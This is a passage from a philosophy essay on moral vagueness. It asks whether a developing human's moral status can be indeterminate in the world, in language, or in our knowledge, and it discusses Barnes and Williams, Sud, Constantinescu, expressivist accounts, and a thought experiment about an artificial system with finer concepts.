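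A realist can deny that such properties are identical. Every possible triangle has three sides and three angles, but having three sides seems to be a different property from having three angles. Similarly, many robust realists already think that an act's wrongness is something more than the non-moral features that always accompany it.

### Is the embryo the same being as the child?

Williams gives a fertilized egg and the baby born eight months later as one possible case of vague identity. He finds it natural to say that their identity is vague and that the vagueness is in the world, since it's hard to see how anything ethically deep could depend on how we use a word such as "person." If he is right, Evans's argument applies directly to the fertilized egg and the baby.

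But the embryo's moral status can be unsettled even when its identity is settled. Williams notes that on some views the fertilized egg is the same individual as the baby, although only the baby is a person and so matters morally. On such a view, Ann may have been in the incubator from the beginning, and the only unsettled question is when she gained full moral status.

The two questions do become linked if Ann could not exist without full moral status. The being in the incubator on day 150 is then Ann if it has full moral status, and otherwise a predecessor that she will replace. Since we supposed it was unsettled whether the being has full moral status, it would also be unsettled whether the being is Ann. Evans's argument would then imply that the being is not Ann, and therefore that it does not have full moral status on day 150, contrary to our supposition.

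A realist could answer, following Williams, that the world leaves unsettled whom the phrase "the being in the incubator on day 150" refers to. Williams says the same about an old man on trial for crimes committed in youth. If it is unsettled whether the young criminal survived into old age, it is unsettled whom we refer to when we point at the man in the dock. A simpler answer is that moral status isn't essential to those who have it. Anyone who thinks she was once an embryo without full moral status already believes this.

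### Several candidates for how things are

If Evans's argument does not rule out worldly vagueness in moral status, we still need to know what such vagueness would be. Barnes and Williams's theory is especially relevant because their main example is Fred, a fetus midway through development. They suppose it is indeterminate whether Fred has the cognitive capacities that would make him a person. On their view, he either is a person or is not, but nothing settles which. They deny that he has some halfway property instead, or that he stands in a halfway relation to personhood.

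They describe this with possible worlds, which are complete abstract representations of how things might be. The two actualities in Williams's example of the amoebas are like this. If Fred's personhood is unsettled, there are at least two candidate worlds, one in which he is a person and one in which he is not, and neither determinately misrepresents reality. A claim is determinate if it holds in every candidate, and indeterminate if it holds in some and fails in others.

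In the amoeba example, a statement was true only if it was true in both actualities. Barnes and Williams drop this requirement. They say that exactly one candidate actuality is correct, that it is indeterminate which, and that a statement is true if it is true in the correct one. "Fred is a person" is therefore either true or false, but it is unsettled which.

Fred's personhood is unsettled because his capacities are. A realist who accepts Schoenfield's argument needs the theory to cover a different case, in which everything about the being except its moral status is exact. Suppose that the being on day 150 has a definite body and definite experiences. Two candidates might then look like this:

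| | Candidate A | Candidate B |
|---|---|---|
| The being's body and mind on day 150 | As they actually are | As they actually are |
| Development needed for full moral status | What the being reaches on day 120 | What the being reaches on day 180 |
| Does it have full moral status on day 150? | Yes | No |

"Full moral status" means the same thing in both columns. On a semantic account, the columns would differ only because the phrase stood for a different precise property in each.

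Barnes and Williams accept that there is a precise way things are, but only in the sense that every claim is true or false, and they hold that it is indeterminate which precise way that is. They take this indeterminacy to be a basic feature of reality, as some views take time or possibility to be. The theory may sound like epistemicism, since one candidate is correct and nobody can say which, but an epistemicist explains borderline cases by what we cannot know.

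According to an epistemicist, all-knowing speakers could tell us exactly when the being gains full moral status. But on Barnes and Williams's theory, what these speakers know is presumably unsettled. They know that the being has full moral status on day 150 if candidate A is correct, and that it does not if candidate B is correct.

### How can status depend on settled facts?

Realists usually hold that moral facts supervene on other facts, which means that two beings cannot differ in moral status unless they differ in some other way. Candidates A and B seem to break this rule, because the being has the same body and mind in both but full moral status in only one. They also seem to make moral truths contingent, as if the threshold could have fallen on either day.

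Both worries rest on the assumption that A and B are both possible. Barnes and Williams reject this assumption for a mathematical example, the continuum hypothesis, a claim about the sizes of infinite sets that the standard axioms neither prove nor refute. If the hypothesis is true, it is necessarily true, and if it is false, it is necessarily false. It may also be indeterminate, in which case it holds in some candidates and fails in others, but whichever kind is correct, the other is impossible. In such a case, reality settles neither which candidate is correct nor what is possible.

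To allow for this, Barnes and Williams make all possibilities precise together. Each possible situation has its own set of candidates, which they call a halo, and a selection function picks one candidate from each halo. We test whether something is possible by keeping the selection function fixed and looking at different halos, and whether it is determinate by staying with one halo and changing the selection function.

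Now suppose that another possible situation contains an exact duplicate of the being in the incubator:

| Does it have full moral status? | Selection function 1 | Selection function 2 |
|---|---|---|
| The actual being on day 150 | Yes | No |
| Its exact duplicate in another possible situation | Yes | No |

Each function gives the duplicates the same moral status, so neither breaks the rule that a difference in moral status requires some other difference. A function that gave full moral status to only one of them would break it, but a realist can exclude such functions under Barnes and Williams's conditions on selection functions. Moral truths are also necessary, so on the first function every possible being exactly like this one has full moral status, and on the second none does.

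In this logic, a claim can be necessary without being determinate. If every necessary claim were determinate, every indeterminate claim would be contingent, and a realist could not say that a necessary moral truth was unsettled.

So a realist can keep supervenience, but she has to give up the principle that moral status is settled whenever everything it depends on is settled. For her, it is settled that exact duplicates have the same status, but not always which status they have. Jonas Werner has used a related idea to solve a puzzle about two people caught in a time loop, where it is unclear who harms whom. He argues that a supervaluationist treatment lets us say that the normative facts are indeterminate but still supervene on the other facts, and that the two people's situations are morally symmetrical.

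This shows that the view is consistent, but it doesn't explain why the link between development and moral status would be unsettled for this being and settled for a three-year-old. Sud observes that anyone who thinks wrongness is perfectly natural, although it supervenes on physical facts, already accepts a necessary connection with no deeper explanation. A believer in worldly vagueness must add that some of these connections are unsettled, and she may have no deeper explanation of that either.

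### When does status become unsettled?

Borderline cases must begin and end somewhere, which is a problem here too. If there is a definite set of candidates, there is an exact millisecond at which the being stops clearly lacking full moral status.

Barnes and Williams describe two responses. One lets it be indeterminate which worlds are candidates, and so requires a logic weaker than S5. It can then be unsettled whether the being's status is unsettled, unsettled whether *that* is unsettled, and so on. They admit that we may wonder whether we understand claims with many such layers.

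The other response, which attracts one of the two authors, is to deny that the layers make sense. Fred can only be a person or not be one, and "indeterminately a person" isn't a third condition that he could be in, either determinately or indeterminately. Barnes and Williams describe a restricted language that fits this view, in which "determinately" can't appear inside the scope of words such as "possibly" or "there is." Its speakers therefore can't say that there is a first millisecond at which the being's status is unsettled.

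The restriction does not seem to remove the difficulty. A critic could still go through the milliseconds one at a time and ask whether the being determinately lacks full moral status at each. The restriction would also prevent a robust realist from saying that any possible being exactly like this one would be a borderline case too, which she presumably believes. She seems better off with the first response, despite its endless layers.

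### Could a being have a general status but no specific one?

Pickup (2021) notes that theories such as Barnes and Williams's presuppose that reality could be precise, although it is not. On such theories, something is indeterminate when it is unsettled which precise possibility obtains. Quantum mechanics challenges this presupposition. According to Chibeni, an electron in most quantum states is an indeterminate case of every exact position at once. Chibeni suspects that Barnes and Williams's theory is too "classical" to allow for this kind of vagueness.

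Jessica Wilson has proposed an account of worldly indeterminacy that does not use precise candidates. It relies on the distinction between a determinable, which is a general property such as being colored, and its determinates, which are specific ways of having that property, such as being red or being blue. A thing that has a determinable usually has exactly one of its determinates at each level of detail. Wilson thinks worldly indeterminacy occurs when a thing has the determinable but no unique determinate. It may have no determinate, as an electron may have a position but no exact position, or more than one, as an iridescent feather may be red from one angle and blue from another.

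On this account, the feather is definitely colored and definitely has no single color, so reality is not unsettled between two options. Barnes and Williams explicitly avoid saying anything like this about Fred, because they deny that he has a special in-between property.

Wilson's account would suit moral status if it comes in degrees, as mass does. The being in the incubator might then have some moral status on day 150 but no exact amount. This might explain why it seems wrong to ask for the exact millisecond when its status passes the cat's.

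The account is much harder to apply to whether the being has full moral status at all. Having full moral status and lacking it would have to be two specific ways of having some more general property. But lacking a property is not usually a way of having a more general one; colorless glass, for example, does not have colorlessness as its shade. We could invent a property called "moral standing," with "full" and "none" as its determinates, but then even a stone would have moral standing.

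Suppose we accept this property anyway. If the being has moral standing but neither of its determinates, then it does not have full moral status, and the answer to our question is "no." If it has both determinates, we need to know what they are relative to, as the feather's colors are relative to the angle of view, and there is no obvious candidate. Wilson's account therefore seems to work for a different question, about how much the being counts, and to leave the yes-or-no question either answered or obscure. Barnes and Williams's theory fits the yes-or-no question better.

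### Does the idea make sense?

Many philosophers have rejected worldly vagueness before looking at any detailed theory of it. Russell wrote in 1923 that only representations can be vague or precise. A photograph of a man can be blurred, but to call the man himself vague is to mistake a feature of the picture for a feature of the thing. In 1975 Dummett called the notion that things themselves might be vague "not properly intelligible." Lewis argued in 1986 that vagueness is always in our thought or language. On his view, the edge of the Australian outback is vague because there are many regions with slightly different borders and nobody has made one of them the official outback.

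Keil replies that Russell's argument would equally rule out the view that reality is fundamentally precise. If it is a mistake to call things vague, because only representations can be vague, then it is also a mistake to call them precise. Keil also suspects that the objection is mostly about the word "vague," since few people would deny that a cloud has fuzzy or blurred edges.

This helps with clouds more than with moral status, which has no edges in space. A better way to avoid the word "vague" is Timothy Williamson's formulation, which Sud uses: the world is vague if there is a thing and a property such that it is indeterminate whether the thing has the property. If only the word "bald" is vague, a borderline bald man definitely has or definitely lacks each precise property that the word might refer to, so there is no particular property that he indeterminately has. By contrast, someone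 who believes that moral status is vague in the world thinks there is a particular property that the being in the incubator indeterminately has.

This formulation still uses the word "indeterminate," which a skeptic may say she understands only when the source is language or ignorance. Barnes and Williams answer that we all have a general notion of indefiniteness that includes no theory of its source. With a little help, young children can pick out indefinite cases, and they surely know nothing about semantic indecision or unknowable boundaries. We can therefore understand "metaphysically indeterminate" as meaning that something is indefinite and that the source is the world rather than our representations of it. Barnes and Williams think nothing more basic explains metaphysical indeterminacy, so they do not offer this as an account of what it consists in.

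Eklund (2011) criticizes this defense in *Being Metaphysically Unsettled*, and Barnes and Williams, in *Response to Eklund*, describe him as unpersuaded. Chibeni agrees with critics who want more explanation, but still thinks Barnes's definition of worldly vagueness is a useful starting point because it distinguishes the idea from its rivals.

A robust moral realist is in a weak position to complain that the notion of being unsettled in the world has no deeper explanation. She often faces the same complaint about wrongness, and she answers that we can understand a basic feature of reality without being able to define it in other terms. Her answer suggests that she can understand the claim that moral status is unsettled in the world, though it does not show that anything is.

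Lewis later made a weaker charge, that vague objects are unnecessary because we can explain the same facts without them. This is convincing for the outback, since everyone already believes in the many regions that the word might refer to. It is less convincing for moral status, because a realist who wants to explain the vagueness of "full moral status" in the same way needs the plenitude of precise moral properties. Both explanations require additional commitments, so Lewis's appeal to economy doesn't settle which of them she should accept.

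### Akiba's objection

Akiba (2015), in *How Barnes and Williams have failed to present an intelligible ontic theory*, objects that the possible worlds in Barnes and Williams's theory are sets of sentences, which do not contain embryos or any other concrete things. A philosopher who thinks that all vagueness is semantic can agree that there are many such sets and that nothing determines which of them describes reality correctly. So, according to Akiba, such a philosopher does not have to reject anything in their description of the theory.

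Akiba is right that possible worlds of this kind cannot by themselves make a theory of vagueness worldly, but Barnes and Williams do not rely on them for that. They say that their definition of a candidate already uses the notion of determinacy, and that the possible worlds are only an aid to reasoning about it. In setting out their logic, they also assume that the words' meanings are settled. A semantic theorist can accept a table with the same entries as the one for candidates A and B, but she can't accept that "full moral status" refers to the same property in both columns. This disagreement is real, but it comes from what Barnes and Williams say about the source of the indeterminacy, not from the possible worlds.

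Akiba's earlier theory puts the alternatives in reality itself. As Barnes and Williams describe it, reality has a "precisificational" dimension in addition to space and time, and something is indeterminate if it holds at one place along that dimension and not at another. This explains more than calling indeterminacy basic does, but it seems to replace an unsettled question with a settled one. A road that is wide in one town and narrow in the next does not have an unsettled width. Similarly, if the being has full moral status at one place along the extra dimension and lacks it at another, both facts seem settled, and we would want to know why either should guide what we do.

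### Could vague naturalness do the same work?

Sud thinks a realist can have nearly everything she wants from worldly vagueness without believing in it. He disputes the argument that if a property belongs to the world's basic structure and has borderline cases, the world must be vague. If only one precise property in the relevant range is perfectly natural, and "full moral status" refers to that property, then the phrase seems to have a sharp boundary unless the world is vague.

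Sud replies that exactly one precise property might be perfectly natural even though nothing settles which one, because our term "perfectly natural" is semantically vague. He compares this to Kilimanjaro, which is exactly one mountain even though nothing settles which mass of rock it is.

He supports this by considering how "perfectly natural" got its meaning. Lewis introduced the term in a theory on which perfectly natural properties are, among other things, those that make the things sharing them resemble each other. A term introduced this way can be vague if the theory uses vague words. Suppose Mary is clearly a person, and a sorites series runs from Bob 1, who clearly is too, to Bob 100, who clearly is not. If personhood is perfectly natural, Mary resembles Bob 1 in a way that she does not resemble Bob 100. For Bobs near the middle, it is vague whether she resembles them in that way.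 The vagueness of "person" therefore goes together with the vagueness of "resembles," and so with that of "perfectly natural."

Sud's example concerns persons, but the proposal extends easily to moral status:

| | One way of making "perfectly natural" precise | Another way |
|---|---|---|
| The only perfectly natural property in the range | Status from day 120 | Status from day 180 |
| "Full moral status is perfectly natural" | True | True |
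| "The being has full moral status on day 150" | True | False |

Someone who accepts this proposal can say that full moral status belongs to the deep structure of the world and that nothing settles whether the being has it. She does not need to posit many equally fundamental moral properties, because only one is perfectly natural on each way of making the term precise.

Barnes has said that indeterminacy about which things are fundamental is already a kind of metaphysical indeterminacy and does not come from imprecise language. Sud answers by distinguishing the claim that indeterminacy is itself a fundamental feature of reality from the claim that it is indeterminate which features are fundamental. He accepts only the second, and thinks its source can be the word "fundamental." This seems right by Barnes's own test. If "fundamental" is vague, it is also vague which predicates a perfect language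 contains. But each way of making "fundamental" precise gives that language one predicate for moral status, with no borderline cases.

The difficulty is that Sud's proposal weakens the realism. A robust realist says that reality itself sets moral status apart from other properties, however we think or speak. On Sud's proposal, she can still say this truly. But reality does not set status that begins on day 120 apart from status that begins on day 180, because which of them counts as natural depends on how we make one of our words precise. So if two communities drew the line at different days, neither would match reality better than the other, just as on the view that many precise moral properties are fundamental. A realist who cannot accept this has reason to prefer the view that the unsettledness is in the world. On that view, there is a single property of full moral status, and it is special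 however we speak.

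## What if moral realism is false or hard moral cases are not truly vague?

Schoenfield's thesis is conditional, so a philosopher who does not believe the world itself can be vague can accept the thesis and either give up robust realism or deny that any moral question is vague.

Denying vagueness is awkward for some realists because they use it to defend their view. Critics of realism often argue that if there were moral facts, informed and thoughtful people would not disagree about them so persistently. Russ Shafer-Landau and Derek Parfit answer that some disputed questions may be indeterminate and so have no correct answer. Constantinescu argues that realists of their kind cannot use this defense without giving up part of their realism.

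### A dilemma for non-naturalists

Constantinescu's target is non-naturalism, the view that moral properties are real but are not identical or reducible to natural properties, such as causing pain. He attributes seven claims to its defenders. Three of them are that moral sentences express beliefs, that these sentences are true when they correspond to moral facts, and that a moral fact consists in something's having a moral property. The other four are the ones that vagueness threatens:

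- Objectivism: Moral facts and properties do not depend on our minds.
- Supervenience: Things cannot differ morally unless they also differ in their natural properties.
- Non-reductivism: Moral properties are a kind of their own.
- Rationalism: Moral facts by their nature give us reasons.

Abe, the psychotherapist, may spend one hour with his distraught patient but not eight. Suppose he spends two hours, and this is a borderline case of a permissible act. Either permissibility is a vague property, or it is sharp and the vagueness has some other source. Constantinescu argues that both options raise problems.

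On an account from Stewart Shapiro, speakers' conventions determine which property a word stands for, and the property is vague where the conventions don't settle whether the word applies. If permissibility is vague in this way, it depends on us, contrary to Objectivism. Shapiro limits this dependence by saying that speakers' judgments matter only in borderline cases. Constantinescu replies that the same act can be clearly permissible compared with one set of alternatives and borderline compared with another. Its permissibility would then consist partly in facts about speakers in one context but not in the other, and he thinks this breaks the connection between natural and moral properties that is meant to explain Supervenience.

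The alternative is that permissibility is vague in the world. Gideon Rosen and Nicholas Smith treat an exact shade of blue as a sharp property, and blue as a vague one because it covers a range of shades. Constantinescu adds that the range must lack exact ends, since "taller than 186 cm but not taller than 189 cm" covers a range and is still sharp. Calling something blue means saying that it has this shade, or that one, or another. He argues that permissibility likewise matches a long list of sharp properties joined by "or." If those properties are natural, a naturalist can say that permissibility is just having one of them, which puts Non-reductivism in doubt.

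A non-naturalist can answer that the properties on the list are themselves moral, but then she has to defend sharp moral properties. Constantinescu considers three ways to do so:

- The basic moral properties might be so specific that each belongs to a single act, such as being courageous exactly as Carrie was when she saved a baby from drowning. But to say what this has in common with Dana's defending a friend from attackers, we have to say that both acts were courageous, and that brings back the general, vague property.
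- There might be a plenitude of precise properties of permissibility, as on Sud's account. Constantinescu doubts that a non-naturalist could explain why moral reality has such an odd structure.
- Permissibility might have one boundary that we cannot know. Constantinescu's objections about Abe's decisive nanosecond are meant to show that this conflicts with Rationalism or with Supervenience.

He concludes that these difficulties may be surmountable, but that the resulting non-naturalism would differ considerably from what some of its leading defenders take it to be.

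The argument against properties that are vague in the world matters most to Schoenfield, and it seems to be the weakest part of the dilemma. A list of only the properties that clearly make an act permissible leaves out the borderline cases, some of which may be permissible. If the list includes every property that in fact makes an act permissible, nothing settles what is on it. Either way, permissibility has no settled list to reduce to. Non-naturalists also face this threat whether or not morality is vague, because anyone who accepts Supervenience already thinks that each moral property matches some combination of natural ones. They usually reply that two properties can always occur together without being identical. The dilemma therefore gives little trouble to a realist who accepts worldly vagueness, but a realist who cannot accept it has even fewer options.

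Cheryl could become a naturalist and remain a realist. Constantinescu thinks naturalists avoid the difficulties with vague properties because they can identify permissibility with a set of acts that has blurred edges. But if usage determines which set "permissible" stands for, she could again settle her question by consulting the anthropologist.

### What does a borderline moral judgment express?

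Dougherty notes that error theorists, who think that all our moral judgments are false because there are no moral facts, can simply deny that there is any ethical vagueness to explain. On their view, both the being in the incubator on day 150 and the three-year-old clearly lack moral status.

Expressivists want to keep ordinary moral talk. They hold that when we call an act wrong, we express an attitude toward it, such as disapproval, rather than describe it. They then have to say what we express when we call an act a borderline case of wrongness.

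In *The Problem of Ethical Vagueness for Expressivism*, Baima (2014) argues that expressivists have no good answer to the problem of ethical vagueness. In his example, a community keeps a jar of 5,000 pennies for people who need change. Tom watches Jessica take one penny on the first day and 3,000 on the third. On the second day, she takes a number that makes it unclear whether she has done wrong. On the version of expressivism Baima discusses, to judge an act wrong is to approve of anger at it. Tom approves of anger about the 3,000 pennies and of not being angry about the single penny, but it is unclear what attitude he has toward what Jessica did on the second day.

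He might weakly approve of being angry. But this could mean either that he is unsure whether Jessica did wrong or that he is sure she did something slightly wrong, and an expressivist has to distinguish the two. Or he might think indifference is appropriate. That may be acceptable for pennies, but Baima points out that it is not for abortion. Suppose a pregnant woman's obligations depend on whether she is responsible for the fetus's need of her, and her contraceptive was 50 percent effective. It may be borderline whether she is responsible, yet people can care a great deal about the answer.

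Baima also argues that if Tom neither approves nor disapproves of anger, his state amounts to a contradiction. This seems wrong, because lacking two opposed attitudes is different from having both. But judging a case borderline takes more than lacking both attitudes, since someone who has never heard of the jar lacks them too.

Constantinescu suggests that expressivists could start from ambivalence, though he offers this only as the beginning of an account. When there are legitimate considerations on both sides, we often think a person ought to feel torn, at least for a while, and we criticize people who are insensitive to the conflict. A borderline act might then be one toward which ambivalence is appropriate.

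Gamester (2025), in *Expressivism and Moral Vagueness*, develops a fuller expressivist account, starting from a problem about truth. Expressivists typically say that calling a moral claim true is just making the claim again. This lets them say that "stealing is wrong" is true, but it prevents them from saying that a borderline claim is neither true nor false. If "the diversion is wrong" is not true, then the diversion is not wrong, so the claim is false.

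The standard explanations of vagueness do not fit expressivism easily. An account that locates vagueness in the world requires moral properties, but expressivists start from a picture of the world without them. Williamson's epistemicism requires that small changes in how we use moral words would change what they apply to, but expressivists often defend their view by appealing to the intuition that the meanings of moral words are stable. On a semantic account, "wrong" might be vague because we have never settled how strong the disapproval it expresses must be. Gamester objects that anyone who disapproves of an act to any degree seems to think it at least somewhat wrong.

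He therefore asks what it is to *think* that a moral question is indeterminate. He answers that it means thinking that the non-moral facts, given the correct moral principles, do not warrant a verdict either way. Suppose Batman does not know whether a button is connected to explosives. He is unsure whether it would be wrong for the Joker to press it, but he should not think the question indeterminate, because the wiring would settle it. By contrast, someone who knows everything about Darryl's afternoon in the park may think that no further fact would settle whether Darryl may look away for 30 seconds.

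Gamester then proposes a general test, on which a moral claim is determinately the case if and only if, for every reasonable inquirer, it is the only stable verdict they could in principle reach through moral inquiry. If neither a claim nor its denial passes this test, the matter is indeterminate.

### How much does giving up realism help?

If this account works, an expressivist can say that the being in the incubator is a borderline case without believing that there are a great many precise moral properties or that the world leaves moral questions unsettled. She can also avoid the problem raised by the anthropologist, because she does not think the correct moral principles depend on how people use words.

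She still faces the sorites. "Warrant," "reasonable" and "stable" are all vague, so there is no clear point at which the facts stop warranting the verdict that one may terminate the being rather than the cat. If she keeps classical logic, she must also accept that there is a first millisecond at which doing so becomes wrong, and Hawthorne's argument about Darryl applies to her as it does to a realist. Expressivism also explains what someone deciding on day 150 would be doing if they called the act permissible, but not whether they should call it that.

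### Can we deny that moral questions are vague?

A realist may instead deny that there is any moral vagueness. Ronald Dworkin held that moral questions always have determinate answers. This is easy to accept for some strict rules. As Constantinescu observes, a Kantian may say that a person stops being honest at the first lie. But he also gives an example from Roy Sorensen that no simple rule seems to settle. Drawing 5,000 milliliters of blood from someone for tests is wrong and drawing one is not, yet drawing one milliliter less never seems to turn a wrong act into a permissible one.

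Baima considers two arguments against moral vagueness. The first appeals to caution. If it is vague whether an act is wrong, we should avoid it, and if we should avoid it, it is wrong. So every apparently borderline act is simply wrong. In the incubator case, this argument would protect the developing human as soon as its status became unclear. Baima replies that it is often unclear what caution requires. If we mistakenly hold the woman with the unreliable contraceptive responsible, we may severely violate her autonomy, but the opposite mistake may also have bad consequences. Also, the unclear cases in a sorites series have no clear beginning, so it would still be vague when caution starts to apply.

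The second argument attributes the vagueness to non-moral words. Perhaps it is wrong to take more than a few pennies, and only "few" is vague. Baima answers that "a few" here means roughly "as many as it is appropriate to take," so deciding what counts as a few already involves the moral question. A realist would add that, as with "pain," she still has to ask which of the possible precise meanings matters morally.

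### Jack, Herbert and the coin

Sud's *Vagueness, Normativity, and Inescapable Questions* discusses a better reason to doubt that hard moral cases are vague, given by Ruth Chang and Ryan Wasserman. Chang imagines that Jack has to sort people into bald and not bald. When he comes to Herbert, a borderline case, he can comfortably flip a coin, and afterwards he has nothing left to wonder about. If Jill puts Herbert in the other group, she and Jack do not really disagree.

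Now suppose Jack has to say whether it would be morally better for Regina to keep her promise to go to the party or to help the stranger. He would not feel comfortable flipping a coin, and if Jill gave the opposite answer, they would have a real disagreement. Wasserman similarly observes that there seems to be no fact of the matter about whether a borderline man is bald, but that hard moral comparisons do not seem that way.

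Chang concludes that hard comparisons involve two options being on a par, not vagueness. Wasserman argues that to vindicate the impression that there is a hidden fact, we must treat evaluative properties as natural ones, with a boundary we have not found. This resembles the "classical magnets" view, on which there is no moral vagueness, only ignorance. Sud objects that Wasserman's view does not explain why we are tempted to reason from each case in a moral series to the next, or why the boundary is hidden from us. He also doubts that he understands how two options on a par could be comparable if neither is better and they are not equally good.

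Martin Peterson offers another explanation of hard cases in *The Dimensions of Consequentialism* (2013), where he argues that rightness comes in degrees. When considerations such as well-being and equality favor different acts, an act can be right to some degree without being entirely right. Regina's choice might then be hard because neither option is entirely right. The view also suits the incubator case in one respect, because ending the being's life rather than the cat's could become gradually less right, without suddenly changing from permissible to gravely wrong.

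But Gamester points out that being wrong to an intermediate degree is different from being a borderline case of wrongness, and he thinks permissibility does not come in degrees at all. We could know exactly how right a 30-second diversion was and still ask whether Darryl may look away for that long. Degrees of rightness, like degrees of moral status, still leave us to locate a boundary, in this case between acts that are entirely right and acts that are slightly less so. And if Regina learned that her two options were equally right, she would still have to choose between them.

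### Questions we cannot drop

Sud agrees that hard moral cases stay perplexing, but he thinks vagueness can explain this. He begins by asking what is special about Herbert. Our inability to know whether Herbert is bald is not enough to set him apart, because we will never know the seventeenth significant digit of the temperature at the hottest point inside the sun, yet we can sensibly wonder what it is. Not caring doesn't explain it either, since someone can be indifferent to an unsolved problem in mathematics and still think it has an answer.

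According to Sud, borderline cases are special because judging Herbert to be borderline bald closes the question of whether he is bald, whereas Regina's question stays open even if she accepts that she will never find the answer.

To explain why the question about Herbert closes, Sud builds on Eklund's theory that vague concepts come with inconsistent rules. Anyone who understands "bald" is disposed to accept that a man with no hair is bald, that a man with 50,000 hairs is not, and that one more hair never makes the difference. We cannot follow all these rules if we consider every case in between. Sud thinks the best way to avoid contradiction is to stop asking about the middle cases. He compares this to William III of England, who could believe that England would be able to avoid war with France without having any opinion about nuclear war, which he was in no position to consider. We lose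 little by dropping the question about Herbert, because we can ask how many hairs he has instead.

Regina has no precise question to put in place of hers. Sud also argues that she cannot simply drop it, drawing on Christine Korsgaard's claim that we cannot avoid choosing, since even standing still is something we choose to do:

1. If Regina refuses to consider what she ought to do, she is deciding to behave on a whim.
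2. A rational agent decides to behave on a whim only if she decides that this is permissible.
3. Regina cannot decide that it is permissible, because it is not permissible if she ought to help the stranger, and she does not know whether she ought to.
4. So, if she is rational, she cannot refuse to consider what she ought to do.

She therefore remains pulled in both directions, and it seems to her that something is left to discover. We can explain this without a hidden fact, by assuming only that agents like her have to act and that they decide how to act by asking what they ought to do. Sud concludes that her perplexity doesn't show that philosophers could guide her further, and that we would do better to learn to live with it.

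Someone might reject the third step and say that once Regina sees that her case is borderline, she may choose either option. Many people do flip coins over hard choices. But saying that both options are permissible is itself an answer to her question, so she hasn't dropped it. And if it is unsettled whether she ought to help the stranger, it is also unsettled whether she may decide by flipping a coin.

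If Sud is right, Chang's and Wasserman's observation does not show that hard moral cases are free of vagueness. His account also weakens one objection to the semantic view. Dougherty doubted that a woman deciding about a nineteen-week fetus would feel relieved to learn that our conventions leave "permissible" undecided in her case. Sud can agree that she wouldn't, because she would still have to decide what to do. But someone who thinks vagueness is in the world can explain why she keeps asking in the same way, so her perplexity favors neither view.

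### Do questions about moral status stay open?

Sud does not claim that every moral question stays open. He expects borderline cases of "generous" or "good" to close the question more easily, because these words plausibly depend on a vague threshold along some scale. "Full moral status" might seem to be a term of this kind.

Suppose, though, that Jack has to sort a row of incubators by whether the being inside has full moral status, and that the hospital will switch off the incubators of those that lack it. When he comes to the being on day 150, he will surely not be comfortable flipping a coin. He might be if he were only choosing captions for textbook pictures. This suggests that the question stays open largely because we have to decide how to treat the being. We could then stop asking about its status and ask directly whether we may kill it to save two others, though we could not drop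 this second question. Sud's explanation would apply, and our perplexity would not be evidence of a further, hidden fact about the being's status.

Jack might hesitate even over the captions, because he wonders whether there is anyone in the incubator. Sud mentions "conscious" as another concept that may resist closure, since we can always wonder whether a developing fetus is conscious. He hopes his strategy will extend to such concepts, but it is not obvious how. We ask whether the fetus is conscious at least partly to find out what the world is like. A complete description of its nerve cells does not seem to replace that question the way a count of hairs replaces the question about Herbert.

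It therefore matters what Jack is still wondering about. If he knows everything about the being's experience but wonders what we owe the being, the need to decide can explain why he keeps wondering. If he wonders whether it feels anything, he may be ignorant of a fact, in which case his perplexity is no sign that its moral status is vague.

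## Would better concepts, human or artificial, remove the indeterminacy?

Jack sorts the incubators with a fairly crude concept, which divides beings into those with full moral status and those without it. He might hope that finer concepts would settle what he should do on day 150. Whether they could do so depends partly on how we improve a concept.

A legislature could stipulate that a developing human counts as a child from day 150, much as it chooses a voting age. Officials would then know how to apply the law. But if robust realism is true, no vote can give a being moral status, so the law would not settle when a developing human acquires it.

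We can also discover a boundary that nobody had noticed. W. D. Hart argued that "heap of sand" has one at four grains, because the smallest stable heap has three grains on the bottom and one on top. Domosławski (2024) observes in *The omniscient speaker puzzle* that if Hart is right, "heap" only seemed vague until someone found its boundary.

We can also replace one concept with several finer ones, as when we stop asking whether Harry is bald and count his hairs instead. If the new concepts do everything we wanted from the old one, we can leave the old question unanswered.

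### One hundred stages

Suppose that scientists divide development in the incubator into 100 stages. The being clearly lacks full moral status at stages 1 to 39, is a borderline case at stages 40 to 60, and clearly has full moral status at stages 61 to 100. An artificial system has complete information about the being's body and mind at every stage, and its concepts are much finer than ours. What could it tell Jack about stage 50?

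On a semantic account, our usage doesn't settle which of 22 exact properties "full moral status" refers to. One begins at stage 40, the next at stage 41, and so on up to stage 61. An artificial system could name them "status-40" to "status-61." At stage 50, the being has the first eleven properties, status-40 to status-50, and lacks the rest. Sud doubted that any real speaker could draw such fine moral distinctions, but an artificial system might. Its description would leave out no facts and contain no borderline claims.

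Jack would still have to decide whether to switch off the incubator. He must leave it on if the rule forbids killing a being with status-50, but he may switch it off if the rule is instead about status-51. Dougherty says that on a semantic account no candidate stands out with a "special ethical glow," so Jack could not tell from the precise concepts which of them should guide action. He could count how many of the candidate properties the being has, but at stage 50 the count is a tie. Even at stage 55, where the being has 16 of the 22 properties, he would need a reason to weight each property equally, and that is a further moral assumption.

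The system might find that one candidate property stands out, perhaps because the being first feels pain at stage 47. It would then have discovered a boundary, and the semantic account's claim that nothing favored one property over the others would be false.

On an epistemic account, there is a boundary to discover. Suppose it falls between stages 52 and 53. The new names would let the system ask which of the 22 properties is full moral status, but the developmental data would not contain the answer. On Williamson's view, the system would also need to know how our usage determines which property we mean. If the boundary is instead in the world itself, the system would need moral insight. Finer concepts would help in either case only if they led to this further knowledge.

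On a worldly account, there is a single property of full moral status, and nothing settles whether the being has it at stage 50. This is why Dougherty says that a perfectly precise language would be too precise to capture all of reality. Each of the system's exact words either definitely applies to the being or definitely does not, so no sentence built from those words alone can report that the being's moral status is unsettled. If the system redefined "full moral status" so that it began at stage 47, the term would refer to a different property, status-47. To describe everything, the system has to keep at least one word with borderline cases.

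On this account, even the statement "it is unsettled at stages 40 to 60 whether the being has full moral status" is inexact, because "full moral status" has borderline cases however well anyone defines it. If "borderline" is itself vague, 40 and 60 are not exact limits either.

Williams (2017), in *Indeterminate Oughts*, considers the hope that the most basic moral truths are stated in a perfectly precise language, which he calls "moralese," and that our familiar rules only approximate them. He finds it hard to imagine such a language. He also points out that a precise moral code would not remove all the vagueness, because people can bring it back by making promises. If someone promises his family not to work on the weekend and then answers an email late on Friday, the vagueness of "work" and "weekend" can make it unclear whether he has done wrong. If Jack's hospital has promised some parents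 to protect "their child," it may be unclear what the hospital owes them at stage 50, whatever concepts its computers use.

### The omniscient speaker

An artificial system might also know far more than we do about how people use words. Adam Sennet devised a puzzle for epistemicists about someone with this kind of knowledge. Barney lives in a community where the cutoff for "rich" is $40,000. He detects every use of the word and knows exactly how usage determines what it refers to. He wants to keep the cutoff where it is, so whenever a remark would move it, he makes sure another remark moves it back.

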